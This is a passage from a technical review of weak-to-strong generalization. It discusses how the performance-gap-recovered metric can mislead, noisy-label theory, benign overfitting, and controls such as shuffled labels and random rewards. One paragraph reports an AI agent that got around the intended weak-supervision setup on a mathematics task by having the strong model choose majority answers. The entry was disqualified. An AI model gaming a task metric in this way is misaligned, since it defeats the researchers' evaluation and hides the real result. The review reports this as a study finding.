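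Guo and Yang were right to leave the two undefined cells blank. On HellaSwag, the formula would divide a change of −2.8 points by a gap of −0.3 points and give a PGR of about 9. That would look like a large recovery, even though the student did worse than both its supervisor and its ceiling.

A PGR above 1 can also be a real success, since a student may outperform its ceiling model. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a PGR above 1 on science exam questions, where GPT-2-medium models supervised GPT-2-large. The method combines several weak models into a better supervisor, and the two models are close in size. Both factors narrow the gap to the ceiling, which makes PGR more sensitive to noise. With such a pair, a PGR above 1 is strong evidence of success only if the student beats the ceiling model by more than the noise.

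### A student that ignores its labels

With weak supervisors, PGR is numerically stable because the gap is wide, but it is easy to misread. For example, a student might ignore its labels and always score 80%, with a ceiling of 90%. The table shows how its PGR changes as its supervisor improves.

| Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Gain (points) | PGR | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
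| 55 | 80 | 25 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 85 | 80 | −5 | −1.00 | 1.33 |

The labels have no effect on student accuracy, yet PGR falls from 0.71 to −1.00. Someone who saw only the PGR column might conclude that poor supervisors bring out most of a student's ability and good ones hold it back. The gain and the error ratio are misleading in the same way, so readers need the column of student accuracies to see that nothing changed.

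More test questions wouldn't correct the wrong interpretation. The PGR of 0.71 is already measured well, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.80 on 1,000 questions. If a supervisor guesses at random on a balanced yes-or-no task, its accuracy is 50% and PGR becomes (S − 0.50)/(C − 0.50). PGR then measures how far the student has got from chance to its ceiling, whatever the source of its ability. If the student in the table had the same accuracy after training on random labels, its PGR would be 0.75.

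In Anthropic's work with AI agents, one agent on the mathematics task noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. In Anthropic's words, the agent "skipped the teacher entirely" and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. The researchers disqualified the entry after inspecting the method. They couldn't have detected the problem from the PGR score alone, because it is calculated from only three accuracies and doesn't include how the student reached its accuracy.

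In the 2023 results, PGR rose with supervisor size on both the language tasks and chess, which doesn't fit a student that is completely unaffected by its labels. But we can't tell from this rise how much of a given PGR came from the labels, because a student could rely mostly on abilities it already had and still be slightly influenced by supervision.

### Medians, dropped datasets and cut-off plots

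A study that covers many datasets has to combine PGRs of very different reliability. A plain average works badly because one dataset with a small gap can outweigh all the rest. In the results of Guo and Yang, the student of Mistral-7B has PGRs of 0.31 on MMLU and −2.43 on GSM8K, which average −1.06. In the extreme case Franz gives, where the numerator and denominator are independent, normally distributed and both centred on zero, the average of many ratios is no more reliable than a single one.

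Burns and colleagues used the median over their 22 language tasks, which largely solves this problem, but ten of the tasks could have PGRs far below zero without changing the median. They also plotted each task's accuracy separately, so readers can see the variation, and put error bars on PGR when comparing different stopping points.

Another option is to average the accuracies first and calculate one PGR from the averages. For MMLU and GSM8K under Mistral-7B, this gives −0.38 instead of −1.06, because a dataset's influence now depends on the size of its gap. This also fails when some gaps are negative. Across all four datasets, Mistral-7B's average is only 0.2 points below the average ceiling, so the combined PGR is about −33.

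EleutherAI started with 25 datasets and dropped four on which all three models scored above 0.999 on its measure of ranking quality. Three came from ETHICS and the other was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Dropping them was reasonable because there was almost no gap to recover. EleutherAI also cut some extremely low PGRs off one graph, which is more of a concern. The graph compared small classifiers trained on the strong model's internal features, and the missing points were among their worst failures. EleutherAI discloses this in the text, but the graph alone gives too favourable an impression.

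Excluding datasets can also distort comparisons between supervisors of different strengths. As supervisors improve, they reach the ceiling on easy datasets first. If a researcher drops each dataset once that happens, the results for strong supervisors come only from harder datasets, while those for weak supervisors come from all of them. The median PGR could then rise or fall because the mix of datasets changed, even if PGR stayed constant on each one. Using only the datasets that are usable at every supervisor strength would avoid this, but it would shrink the sample.

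Reporting PGR only where its confidence interval is finite also doesn't make the remaining results reliable. Franz warns that the true confidence level of these finite intervals can be far below the stated one. Fieller's method achieves its stated confidence level on average across all intervals, including the unbounded ones, so the guarantee no longer holds when those are removed.

Wen and colleagues avoided both ends of the range by pairing their better-than-random supervisor with a much stronger student. This made PGR workable for comparing methods, but they did not examine supervisors that performed near chance or nearly as well as the student.

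Burns and colleagues tested students on 5,000 chess puzzles, so the measured accuracy of a student that solves half of them has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. An error of that size changes PGR by 0.10 if the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is 7 points, and by 0.35 if the gap is 2 points. The highest PGRs on chess came from supervisors close to their students in size, where the gap is smallest and noise affects PGR the most.

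### Other ways to measure the gain

The next table shows several measures for the two invented cases from the start of the section, with a ceiling of 90% and 1,000 questions for each model. The figures after ± are standard errors, calculated by treating the models' scores as independent.

| Measure | Supervisor at 55%, student at 72.5% | Supervisor at 88%, student at 89% | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
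| PGR | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.61 | The size of the gap |
| PGR with Fieller's 95% interval | 0.40 to 0.59 | every number | Whether the labels caused the gain |
| Absolute gain | 17.5 ± 2.1 points | 1.0 ± 1.4 points | How much gain was possible |
| Error ratio | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.92 ± 0.11 | Errors that remain even with correct labels |
| Student accuracy | 72.5 ± 1.4% | 89.0 ± 1.0% | The share of the gap recovered |

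Absolute gain has no denominator, so its noise stays within a couple of points across the range. It also lets readers judge whether an effect matters in practice. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' methods on Anthropic's production systems, they reported an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The same improvement would add 0.25 to PGR with a 2-point gap, which would look like progress, but only 0.01 with a 35-point gap. However, absolute gain has to shrink as the supervisor approaches the ceiling, so a falling gain is weak evidence that students learn less well from good supervisors.

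The error ratio is more stable than PGR as long as the ceiling is well below 100%, because it divides by the supervisor's whole error rate rather than by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. But its best achievable value depends on the supervisor. With a ceiling of 90%, a student that recovers the whole gap has an error ratio of 0.22 under the 55% supervisor and 0.83 under the 88% supervisor, so the same success looks much less impressive with better labels.

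Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, prefer the ratio for a different reason. They study two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and they measure squared error instead of accuracy. When the supervisor's error is very small, they argue, PGR is "not a fine enough measure" because very different students all score close to 1. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.0001, a student with an error of 0.000001 has a PGR of at least 0.99, and a student with an error a hundred times smaller has a PGR of at least 0.9999, so the two look almost the same on a plot. They therefore describe how the student's error shrinks as a power of the supervisor's. This makes sense when errors can approach zero, but it is harder to apply to language tasks, where the ceiling model still makes many mistakes.

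Dong and colleagues' outperforming ratio addresses a more practical question, whether to use the weak supervisor at all. It divides the error of the strong model after finetuning on the limited supply of correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. When the ratio is below 1, a developer would do better to train the strong model directly on the correct labels. The formula doesn't include the supervisor's accuracy, so the ratio stays stable when the supervisor nears the ceiling. But if a researcher strengthens the supervisor by giving it more correct labels, the strong model in the comparison gets those labels too, so the ratio can fall even as the student improves.

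When an experiment fixes the student, plotting student accuracy against supervisor accuracy is the safest starting point. A student that ignores its labels appears as a flat line, and lines for the ceiling and for equal accuracy show the gain and the remaining gap at each point. Readers need only the two students' accuracies to tell whether a better supervisor produced a better student. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between those accuracies is at most 2.2 points if the students' scores are independent, and smaller if they are positively correlated.

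Xue and colleagues take this approach with far more supervisors than most studies. They fix a strong model and measure its error directly under 150 supervisors on molecular prediction tasks, and under 22 and 28 supervisors in two sets of language experiments. With so many points, no single noisy result can determine the shape of the curve. The drawback of using raw error or accuracy is that results from different tasks are hard to combine. An accuracy of 70% can be close to perfect on one task and barely above chance on another, so a study of many tasks needs either a separate plot for each or a rescaling such as PGR.

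## What a student can learn from labels barely better than chance

Random guesses contain no information, so a student can't learn anything from them. But in theory, a student can become almost perfect by training on labels with only 51% accuracy, if it has enough of them and the supervisor's mistakes don't form a pattern that the student readily picks up. Few experiments use supervisors this weak, but theory covers them in some detail.

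### The price of random flips

Suppose a supervisor flips the correct answer to each yes-or-no question independently with probability e. If "yes" is +1 and "no" is −1, the average label when the correct answer is "yes" falls from 1 to (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. Each label is still +1 or −1, so near chance the labels scatter about as widely as they can. The noise in an average of m labels falls in proportion to 1/√m, so a student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the weaker signal equally clearly.

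| Supervisor accuracy | 1 − 2e | Flipped labels needed per correct label | Correct labels worth as much as 20,000 flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.6 | 12,800 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 | 800 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 | 200 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 8 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | 0 |

The largest training sets in the Qwen-14B experiments had 20,000 examples. If the errors were random flips, a set of that size would be equivalent to thousands of correct labels at 75% accuracy but only eight at 51%. Each time the supervisor's lead over guessing halves, the student needs four times as many labels to learn the same amount. By the same formula, discarding half the dataset to remove poor labels helps if it raises the accuracy of the rest from 55% to more than about 57%.

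The result goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), which considers a learner with a finite list of N candidate rules, one of them correct. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with the noisy labels at rate e. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of inputs disagrees at rate ε(1 − e) + (1 − ε)e, which is higher by only ε(1 − 2e), and the learner needs enough labels to detect that difference. The paper shows that 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2e))² labels are enough, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Because N appears inside a logarithm, a much longer list of candidates requires only slightly more labels.

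Perfectly correct labels also let a learner reject a rule after a single mismatch, an advantage the table doesn't show. With noisy labels, the learner has to compare how often each rule disagrees with the labels.

The learner doesn't need to know e in advance. Angluin and Laird give a procedure that estimates an upper limit for it, and the number of labels this takes also grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². They prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels can be computationally intractable even for simple kinds of rules, so having enough labels doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm can use them.

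The label requirement in the table applies only if the flips are independent of the input. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of input. The labels are wrong 60% of the time on one kind, which makes up a tenth of the data, and 48% of the time on the other, so overall accuracy is 50.8%. With unlimited labels, a learner would follow the majority label on each kind of input and reach 90% accuracy, but more labels would not correct its errors on the remaining tenth.

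Different numbers reverse the outcome. Suppose the labels are wrong 51% of the time on nine tenths of the inputs and 30% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is slightly higher, at 51.1%, but a learner that followed the majority label for each kind of input would score 10%. The final accuracy of a learner flexible enough to treat each kind separately depends on the share of inputs where the labels are right more often than not, which is hard to infer from an average accuracy near 50%.

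Errors that an adversary chooses are far more damaging than random ones. *Learning From Noisy Examples* shows that learning is possible at any rate of random label flips below one half. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a limit of ε/(1 + ε) on the fraction of examples an adversary can corrupt if the learner must keep its error below ε. For a target error of 10%, learning becomes impossible once the adversary controls about 9% of the data.

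### Why boosting is not a precedent

Boosting, a machine learning technique from around 1990, also builds an accurate classifier out of classifiers that barely beat guessing. AdaBoost, its best-known version, trains a simple classifier on correctly labelled data, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, trains another classifier on the reweighted data, and repeats. The final answer is a weighted vote of all the classifiers.

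If every classifier beats guessing by at least γ on its own reweighted data, the vote's error on the training examples after T rounds is at most exp(−2γ²T). This bound falls below 10% after 116 rounds if the classifiers are 60% accurate, and after about 11,500 rounds if they are 51% accurate. The number of rounds needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the classifiers' error rate. The number of labels needed grows the same way when a fraction e of them are flipped.

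However, boosting needs correct labels in every round to identify which examples the last classifier got wrong. A student in a weak-to-strong experiment has only weak labels. If those are 51% accurate, a perfect student would disagree with 49% of them, and reweighting would push it towards the wrong labels. Boosting also requires each new classifier to beat guessing on data that gives more weight to the examples earlier classifiers got wrong. A weak supervisor provides only one set of labels, which may not beat guessing on the questions that matter most.

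### A near-perfect student of a supervisor that guesses

Unlike random flips, a real supervisor's errors depend on the input, because a trained model normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same input. A capable student could therefore learn to reproduce those errors. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses a case where the student could copy its supervisor exactly, but the student's accuracy approaches 100% while the supervisor's approaches 50%.

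Both models in the analysis are linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. These features represent what pretraining has produced. They are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the sign of one of them, x*, gives the correct answer. The student has many more features than training examples. A small group of features, including x*, has a larger variance than the rest, which is called a spiked covariance model.

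The supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, scaled differently, so the student can match any supervisor exactly by choosing suitable weights for the shared features and setting the other weights to zero. The subset includes x*, but x* stands out less from the minor features in the supervisor than in the student.

The supervisor trains on n correct labels and then labels a larger set for the student. Many weightings would reproduce every training label, and each model uses the one with the smallest total squared weight, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. The student therefore reproduces all the wrong labels in its training set. If it still does well on new examples, its overfitting is called benign.

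On a new example, the student's score is A·x* + B·g, where g is a standard normal variable independent of x*, and x* is scaled to have variance 1. A is the signal that survives training and B is the noise that training adds. The student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(A/B)/π

A ratio of 0.03 gives 51% accuracy, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The same formula describes the supervisor, so its near-chance accuracy means x* contributes little to its score. The rest of the score comes mainly from a vast number of minor features, each with a tiny weight.

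The student can improve on the weak labels because a feature contributes more to the student's score when it has a larger variance or correlates more strongly with those labels. The feature x* correlates only slightly with the labels, but it has a large variance for the student, so training amplifies its contribution. The supervisor's errors come mainly from features that have a small variance for the student, so the student reproduces those errors only weakly on new examples. The student also learns chance correlations between the labels and its other features, but these shrink relative to the signal as the number of labels grows.

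The theorem expresses all quantities as powers of n. The table defines the symbols, with primes for the supervisor's features, and adds an invented example that meets the theorem's conditions. (Here r is an exponent, unrelated to the slope r used earlier for student accuracy.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Size if n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | The student has n^p features | 2 | 100 million |
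| r | n^r of them are prominent | 0.5 | 100 |
| q | Prominent features hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance | 0.9 | 0.025% |
| p′ | The supervisor has n^p′ features | 1.6 | 2.5 million |
| r′ | n^r′ of them are prominent | 0.5 | 100 |
| q′ | Prominent features hold a share n^(−q′) of the total variance | 0.9 | 0.025% |
| u | The student trains on n^u weak labels | above 1.2 | above 63,000 |

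In the example, a prominent feature has about 250 times the variance of a minor one for the student, but only about 6 times for the supervisor.

The supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% as n grows if 2(q′ + r′) is greater than p′ + 1. In the example, 2.8 is greater than 2.6. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if

u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and approaches 50% if u is below that threshold. The two terms inside the minimum correspond to two sources of noise. The term 1 − r reflects chance correlations with the other prominent features, and p + 1 − 2(q + r) reflects chance correlations with the minor ones. In the example, the threshold is 1.4 − min(0.5, 0.2) = 1.2, or about 63,000 weak labels. The theorem determines only the exponents, so the label counts indicate scale and aren't exact requirements.

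With correct labels, the student's threshold in the example would be n^0.8, or about 1,600. The threshold with weak labels is about 40 times as high.

Wu and Sahai also find settings where the strong model fails if it trains directly on the n correct labels, but succeeds if the weak model trains on them first and then labels many more examples for it. But this can't happen when the supervisor has the same features as the student. If such a supervisor is close to guessing, then under the theorem the student doesn't succeed with any number of weak labels.

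The simulations used n = 50. Each setting had eight supervisors, each trained on 50 correct labels, and 16 students per supervisor, each trained on between 50 and about 160 weak labels. Every model was tested on 100 new examples. Supervisor accuracy stayed close to chance, while student accuracy rose with the number of weak labels. The theory correctly predicted which settings would produce weak-to-strong generalization. In every setting, a student trained on correct labels did better than one trained on the same number of weak labels.

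The simulated students didn't jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit as n grows, but it shows that the limit predicts accuracy poorly in small experiments. A single student's accuracy measured on 100 examples has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so the evidence comes from averages over many students.

Wu and Sahai also tried a simpler student, which averages the features of the examples in each class instead of fitting every label. It did significantly better than the student that fitted them all. Averaging resembles the first few steps of gradient descent, so this result is evidence for stopping training early.

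### When the student imitates its supervisor

The theorem requires the supervisor's errors to lie mostly in directions that are minor in the student's features. If much of the supervisor's weight instead falls on a direction that is minor for the supervisor but moderately prominent for the student, Wu and Sahai expect that a student given enough labels would learn that direction too and imitate the supervisor, which does little better than guessing. They describe this case but do not prove it.

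Li and Cai show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a linear student would have a squared error of A after training on correct labels, and its supervisor has a squared error of E. If the features have enough dimensions, the student's error can take any value from A to A + E, depending on how much of the supervisor's error it inherits. This range widens as the supervisor gets worse, so the supervisor's overall error is least useful for predicting the student's error when the supervisor is near chance.

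Even with unlimited unlabelled data, a developer can't determine whether a student beats its supervisor without some correct labels. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and students, in which only the hidden correct answers differ. The student beats its supervisor in one situation and does worse than it in the other.

The theorem also applies only to fewer than n^(q + r) labels, which is about 400,000 in the example. It requires u to be less than (p + 1 + q + r − q′ − r′)/2, a condition Wu and Sahai introduce for technical reasons but believe is essentially tight. Once labels far outnumber features, they expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its supervisor. With that many labels, a linear student can recover the supervisor's weights almost exactly, so fitting the labels leads it to reproduce the supervisor's answers on new examples too.

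More labels always bring the student closer to the correct rule if the label errors are independent random flips. But if the supervisor is a fixed model that the student can represent, more labels help at first and eventually teach the student the supervisor's own rule. The small simulations use far too few labels to show where more labels would start to hurt.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports such a reversal within a single training run. The inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, and the supervisor, a linear network, does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals. Those inputs made up 30% of the data in the simulation, and the supervisor's overall accuracy was 85.1%. The student, a small nonlinear network, learned the hard signals from inputs that contained both kinds. The supervisor had labelled those inputs correctly from their easy signals.

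With 75 weak labels, the student memorised noise and stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000, it fitted every training label and still beat the supervisor. With 20,000, it came close to perfect accuracy early in training, then got worse as it fitted the wrong labels. The supervisor's labels are near chance on only one part of the data. The supervisor must do well on inputs that contain both signals, so the same mechanism can't help a student whose supervisor is close to guessing everywhere.

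Oh and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in modified images of handwritten digits. As the number of weak labels rose from 500 to 2,500, the student's average gain was −1.4, 2.4, 2.0, 0.8 and then 0.7 points. They ran each experiment five times, and the students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the decline after the peak is only suggestive.

In Wu and Sahai's result, the student's jump from guessing to near-perfect accuracy also depends on the correct answer following a single prominent feature, a condition they argue is essentially necessary. In real data, the correct answer rarely follows one feature so closely. When it doesn't, they would expect the student to move between two intermediate levels of accuracy.

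### At 50% and just below it

When a supervisor flips exactly half its answers at random, the labels are independent of the truth, so no method can learn from them. Wu and Sahai's result is compatible with this because their supervisor's accuracy only approaches 50%. For any finite n, the supervisor is still slightly more accurate than guessing, and the number of weak labels grows fast enough for the student to learn from that small difference.

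A supervisor with 50% accuracy can still provide useful information. On a balanced task, it might answer "yes" to every question but give higher probabilities when "yes" is correct. Its soft labels would then rank the examples usefully, even though its hard labels are worthless. In Wu and Sahai's setting, the supervisor's numerical scores aren't biased towards either answer, so using them instead of hard labels changes only constants.

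If random flips leave fewer than half the labels correct, a student trained on them learns the opposite of the correct rule. Labels that are right 49% of the time contain as much information as labels that are right 51% of the time, but with unlimited labels, a student would approach 0% accuracy when trained on the former and 100% when trained on the latter.

A developer would therefore want to confirm that a near-chance supervisor is above 50%, which takes correct labels. The 95% confidence interval excludes 50% only after about 9,600 test questions for a supervisor measured at 51%, about 380 at 55%, and about 100 at 60%. The developer could instead train the student directly on the 9,600 correct labels. By the table of random flips, they would be as useful as 24 million labels from the 51% supervisor.

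### Newer theories with better supervisors

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has moved towards more realistic students, but most of it assumes that the supervisor is already good. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a two-layer network that learns new features from weak labels over many training steps. They assume that the supervisor's features are almost aligned with the correct one, and their guarantee for the student's alignment is no better than the supervisor's own error. The guarantee doesn't apply to a supervisor close to guessing.

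Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allow a less accurate supervisor but require its correlation with the correct rule to stay above a fixed positive level, however many features there are. This excludes Wu and Sahai's supervisor, whose correlation shrinks towards zero. In their upper bound, the student's error falls during training towards a floor that rises with the square of the supervisor's bias. The bound holds only while that bias is below a set limit, so it does not cover very poor supervisors.

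Xue and colleagues generalise benign overfitting beyond the single data distribution that Wu and Sahai studied. Their condition concerns the part of the correct answer that the supervisor's features miss. If little of that part lies in the student's own main features, the student can fit every weak label and still do well on new examples. The condition depends on how the two models' features overlap and is not specific to supervisors near chance.

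Why a supervisor is weak can matter more than how weak it is. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. A supervisor trained with too small a penalty fits noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can often remove some of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can never beat the supervisor.

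In their setting, the best penalty is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training examples. If a researcher weakens a supervisor by giving it less data without changing its penalty, the penalty can end up too small, and a student may be able to correct this kind of weakness.

In other models, a very poor supervisor cannot produce a near-perfect student. Oliveira and Paquette find that in random feature networks the student's error can shrink at best as the square of the supervisor's, which matches a general lower limit proved by Medvedev and colleagues, so a large supervisor error leaves a large student error. These results use squared error, which depends on the size of the prediction, while Wu and Sahai count only whether its sign is right. A supervisor whose predictions are almost pure noise has a large squared error, but a faint correct signal can still be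 enough to make the sign right.

### A fixed number of labels

In practice, researchers have a limited number of weak labels and keep that number fixed when they change the supervisor. If labels are flipped at random with probability e, m of them train the student about as well as m(1 − 2e)² correct labels. The student stays near its ceiling as long as this equivalent number is well above what it needs, and falls towards its starting point once it isn't.

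To see the shape of the curve, suppose one feature determines the correct answer, another 100 are irrelevant, and all have the same variance. The student averages the features in each class, as in Wu and Sahai's simpler method. Its signal-to-noise ratio is then about 0.08 × (1 − 2e) × √m, which the arctan formula converts into accuracy. The table gives the student's expected accuracy, with its gain over the supervisor in brackets.

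| Supervisor accuracy (%) | 2,000 labels | 20,000 labels | 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 (0) | 50.0 (0) | 50.0 (0) |
| 51 | 52.3 (+1.3) | 57.1 (+6.1) | 69.7 (+18.7) |
| 55 | 60.9 (+5.9) | 76.9 (+21.9) | 91.3 (+36.3) |
| 60 | 69.7 (+9.7) | 86.7 (+26.7) | 95.6 (+35.6) |
| 75 | 83.7 (+8.7) | 94.4 (+19.4) | 98.2 (+23.2) |
| 90 | 89.3 (−0.7) | 96.5 (+6.5) | 98.9 (+8.9) |
| 100 (strong ceiling) | 91.3 | 97.2 | 99.1 |

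Student accuracy rises with supervisor accuracy in every column. The gain rises and then falls, and it peaks closer to chance as the number of labels grows. The peak is at a supervisor accuracy of about 66% with 2,000 labels, 61% with 20,000 and 57% with 200,000. Gains must vanish at 50%, but how soon they start to shrink as supervisor accuracy falls depends on the dataset as much as on the supervisor.

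An experiment with few labels can therefore make near-chance supervisors look useless, even when more labels would show a substantial gain. This may be one reason students gained almost nothing from the smallest supervisors in 2023 experiments on chess puzzles, although chess isn't a yes-or-no task and those supervisors' errors weren't random.

Wu and Sahai's theorem predicts a sharper change. With the student from their example and a fixed budget of n^1.3 labels (about 158,000 when n is 10,000), raising q′ weakens the supervisor by making its prominent features stand out less. When q′ is 0.7, supervisor and student both approach 100% accuracy. At 0.9, the supervisor approaches 50% and the student still approaches 100%. At 1.05, the student would need about 250,000 labels, so it approaches 50% too. The supervisor gets close to chance well before the student does, and between those points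 the supervisor's accuracy is little help in predicting when the student will fail.

All these predictions also depend on how much the student has to learn. In the model of Yao and colleagues, pretraining finds a direction close to the correct rule without any labels, and the weak labels are needed only to determine which end of it means "yes". If the direction is accurate and the label errors are random, a majority vote picks the correct end 90% of the time with about 40 labels at 60% accuracy, or about 4,100 at 51%. Such a student could gain a great deal from a near-chance supervisor, even though nearly all of its ability came from pretraining.

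## Separating what the labels taught from what the student already knew

A student that scores 80% after training on labels from a 52% supervisor has gained 28 points. If the same model could already score 75% with a good prompt, most of that gain has nothing to do with the labels. With Z as the student's zero-shot accuracy, the gain splits into two parts:

S − W = (S − Z) + (Z − W)

The first part is the change from training, here 5 points. The second is the student's head start over its supervisor, here 23 points. Z is constant for a fixed student, so the head start grows as the supervisor gets weaker, which makes gains over near-chance supervisors the hardest to interpret. The change from training is zero for a student that ignores its labels and negative for one that training has harmed, but a harmed student may still beat its supervisor if its head start is large enough.

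### Four controls

Measuring zero-shot accuracy takes only a prompt that describes the task, but the result can easily underestimate the student's existing ability. A model that can work out the answer may still reply in the wrong format, and training on almost any labels would fix that.

Few-shot prompting with weak labels puts a few of the supervisor's labelled examples, say five, in the prompt without changing the student's weights. The examples show the task and the format, but so few labels can't teach much else. If prompting performs as well as finetuning on thousands of weak labels, the other labels added little.

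A shuffled-label control finetunes the student on the same inputs after reassigning the labels at random. The student still sees the text, the answer format and the share of "yes" answers. On a balanced yes-or-no task, shuffled labels are equivalent to a supervisor with 50% accuracy, so this control gives the left end of a curve plotting student accuracy against supervisor accuracy. Exposure to the text alone can matter. In reward modeling, Burns and colleagues first trained students to predict the wording of the replies, ignoring which reply the raters preferred, and PGR rose by roughly 0.10 to 0.20.

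Reversing the task means swapping "yes" and "no" in every weak label. A student that follows its labels will then be wrong about as often as it used to be right, while a student that ignores them will score the same as before.

The table applies these controls to three hypothetical students. Each reaches 80% accuracy after training on many labels from a supervisor that is 60% accurate and makes random errors.

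| Control | Already answers correctly and ignores labels | Has found the right distinction but not which side means "yes" | Learns the rule from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Shuffled labels | 80% | 80% or 20%, by luck | about 50% |
| Reversed labels | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Only 100 weak labels | 80% | 80% in about nine runs out of ten, otherwise 20% | slightly above 50% |

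With the second student, a single shuffled-label run could reach 80% by accident, so an experimenter should repeat the run with several random seeds. The only reliable way to tell the second student from the third is by how many labels each needs. Both need the supervisor, but the second needs it only to choose between two options, and about a hundred poor labels are usually enough for that.

### Untrained students on chess and language tasks

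The pretraining data of the GPT-4 family included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong amateur level. Burns and colleagues wrote each puzzle in the notation of those games, as the list of moves leading up to the position, so a pretrained model only had to continue the list, even without finetuning. Formatting problems are therefore unlikely to have lowered its zero-shot accuracy much. That accuracy rose with model size, and students finetuned on labels from much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same-sized model without finetuning.

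Training on the labels had pulled those students down from a better starting point towards their supervisors' level. In a hypothetical case where the supervisor scores 30%, the untrained model 40% and the trained student 32%, the student beats its supervisor by 2 points because it started 10 points ahead and lost 8 in training. PGR would be slightly positive even though training made the student worse.

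Even training on correct labels didn't always improve on the student's zero-shot performance. When Burns and colleagues trained students on correct solutions to easy puzzles, the students beat the zero-shot baseline on the test set as a whole, but did about as well or slightly worse on hard puzzles.

On seven language tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and moral judgements, a short prompt described the task and asked for a 1 or a 0. Zero-shot accuracy was poor for most model sizes but rose steeply for the largest models. Accuracy with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt also rose steeply for the largest models, and on many of the tasks it came close to their accuracy after finetuning on correct labels. These models evidently had most of the necessary knowledge before any finetuning. The low scores of smaller models are harder to interpret, because a model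 that has only been pretrained may fail to follow the instruction even when it has the relevant knowledge.

Replacing the five correct labels in the prompt with weak ones lowered accuracy, so the labels affected the answers even though there were too few to teach the task. If a supervisor's errors are independent, one that is 60% accurate gets all five labels right only about 8% of the time, and one that is 90% accurate does so about 59% of the time. Prompting with five weak labels did worse than plain finetuning on the full set of weak labels for smaller students, but as well or better for the largest ones. Finetuning with the added confidence term generally beat both.

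Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits more than finetuning from similar questions in the pretraining text. If so, the largest models' prompted scores overstate how easily a developer could draw out knowledge that never appeared in that text. This problem does not affect the ImageNet students, because their pretraining included no class labels.

Another experiment shows that weak labels can change a student's internal features as well as its answers. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the strong model's original features averaged 72% accuracy, and full finetuning on correct labels averaged 82%. Burns and colleagues then finetuned the model on weak labels and used correct labels to train the same kind of classifier on the new features. It averaged 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the first two results. Finetuning on imperfect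 labels had made the correct answer easier for a linear classifier to recover from the features. A comparison with shuffled labels would show how much of the 6-point rise came from the supervisor rather than from further training on the same text.

### Random rewards that improve mathematics

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a reinforcement learning experiment similar to the shuffled-label control. In the standard setup, a model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues replaced the checker with less and less informative rewards. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before this training.

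| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards were random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues linked the difference to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its solutions, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of solutions without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points, about 70% of the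 gain from random rewards.

Several replies concern the test rather than the training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems published after its release. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in its pretraining data, and that random rewards could have raised its score by making it recall answers.

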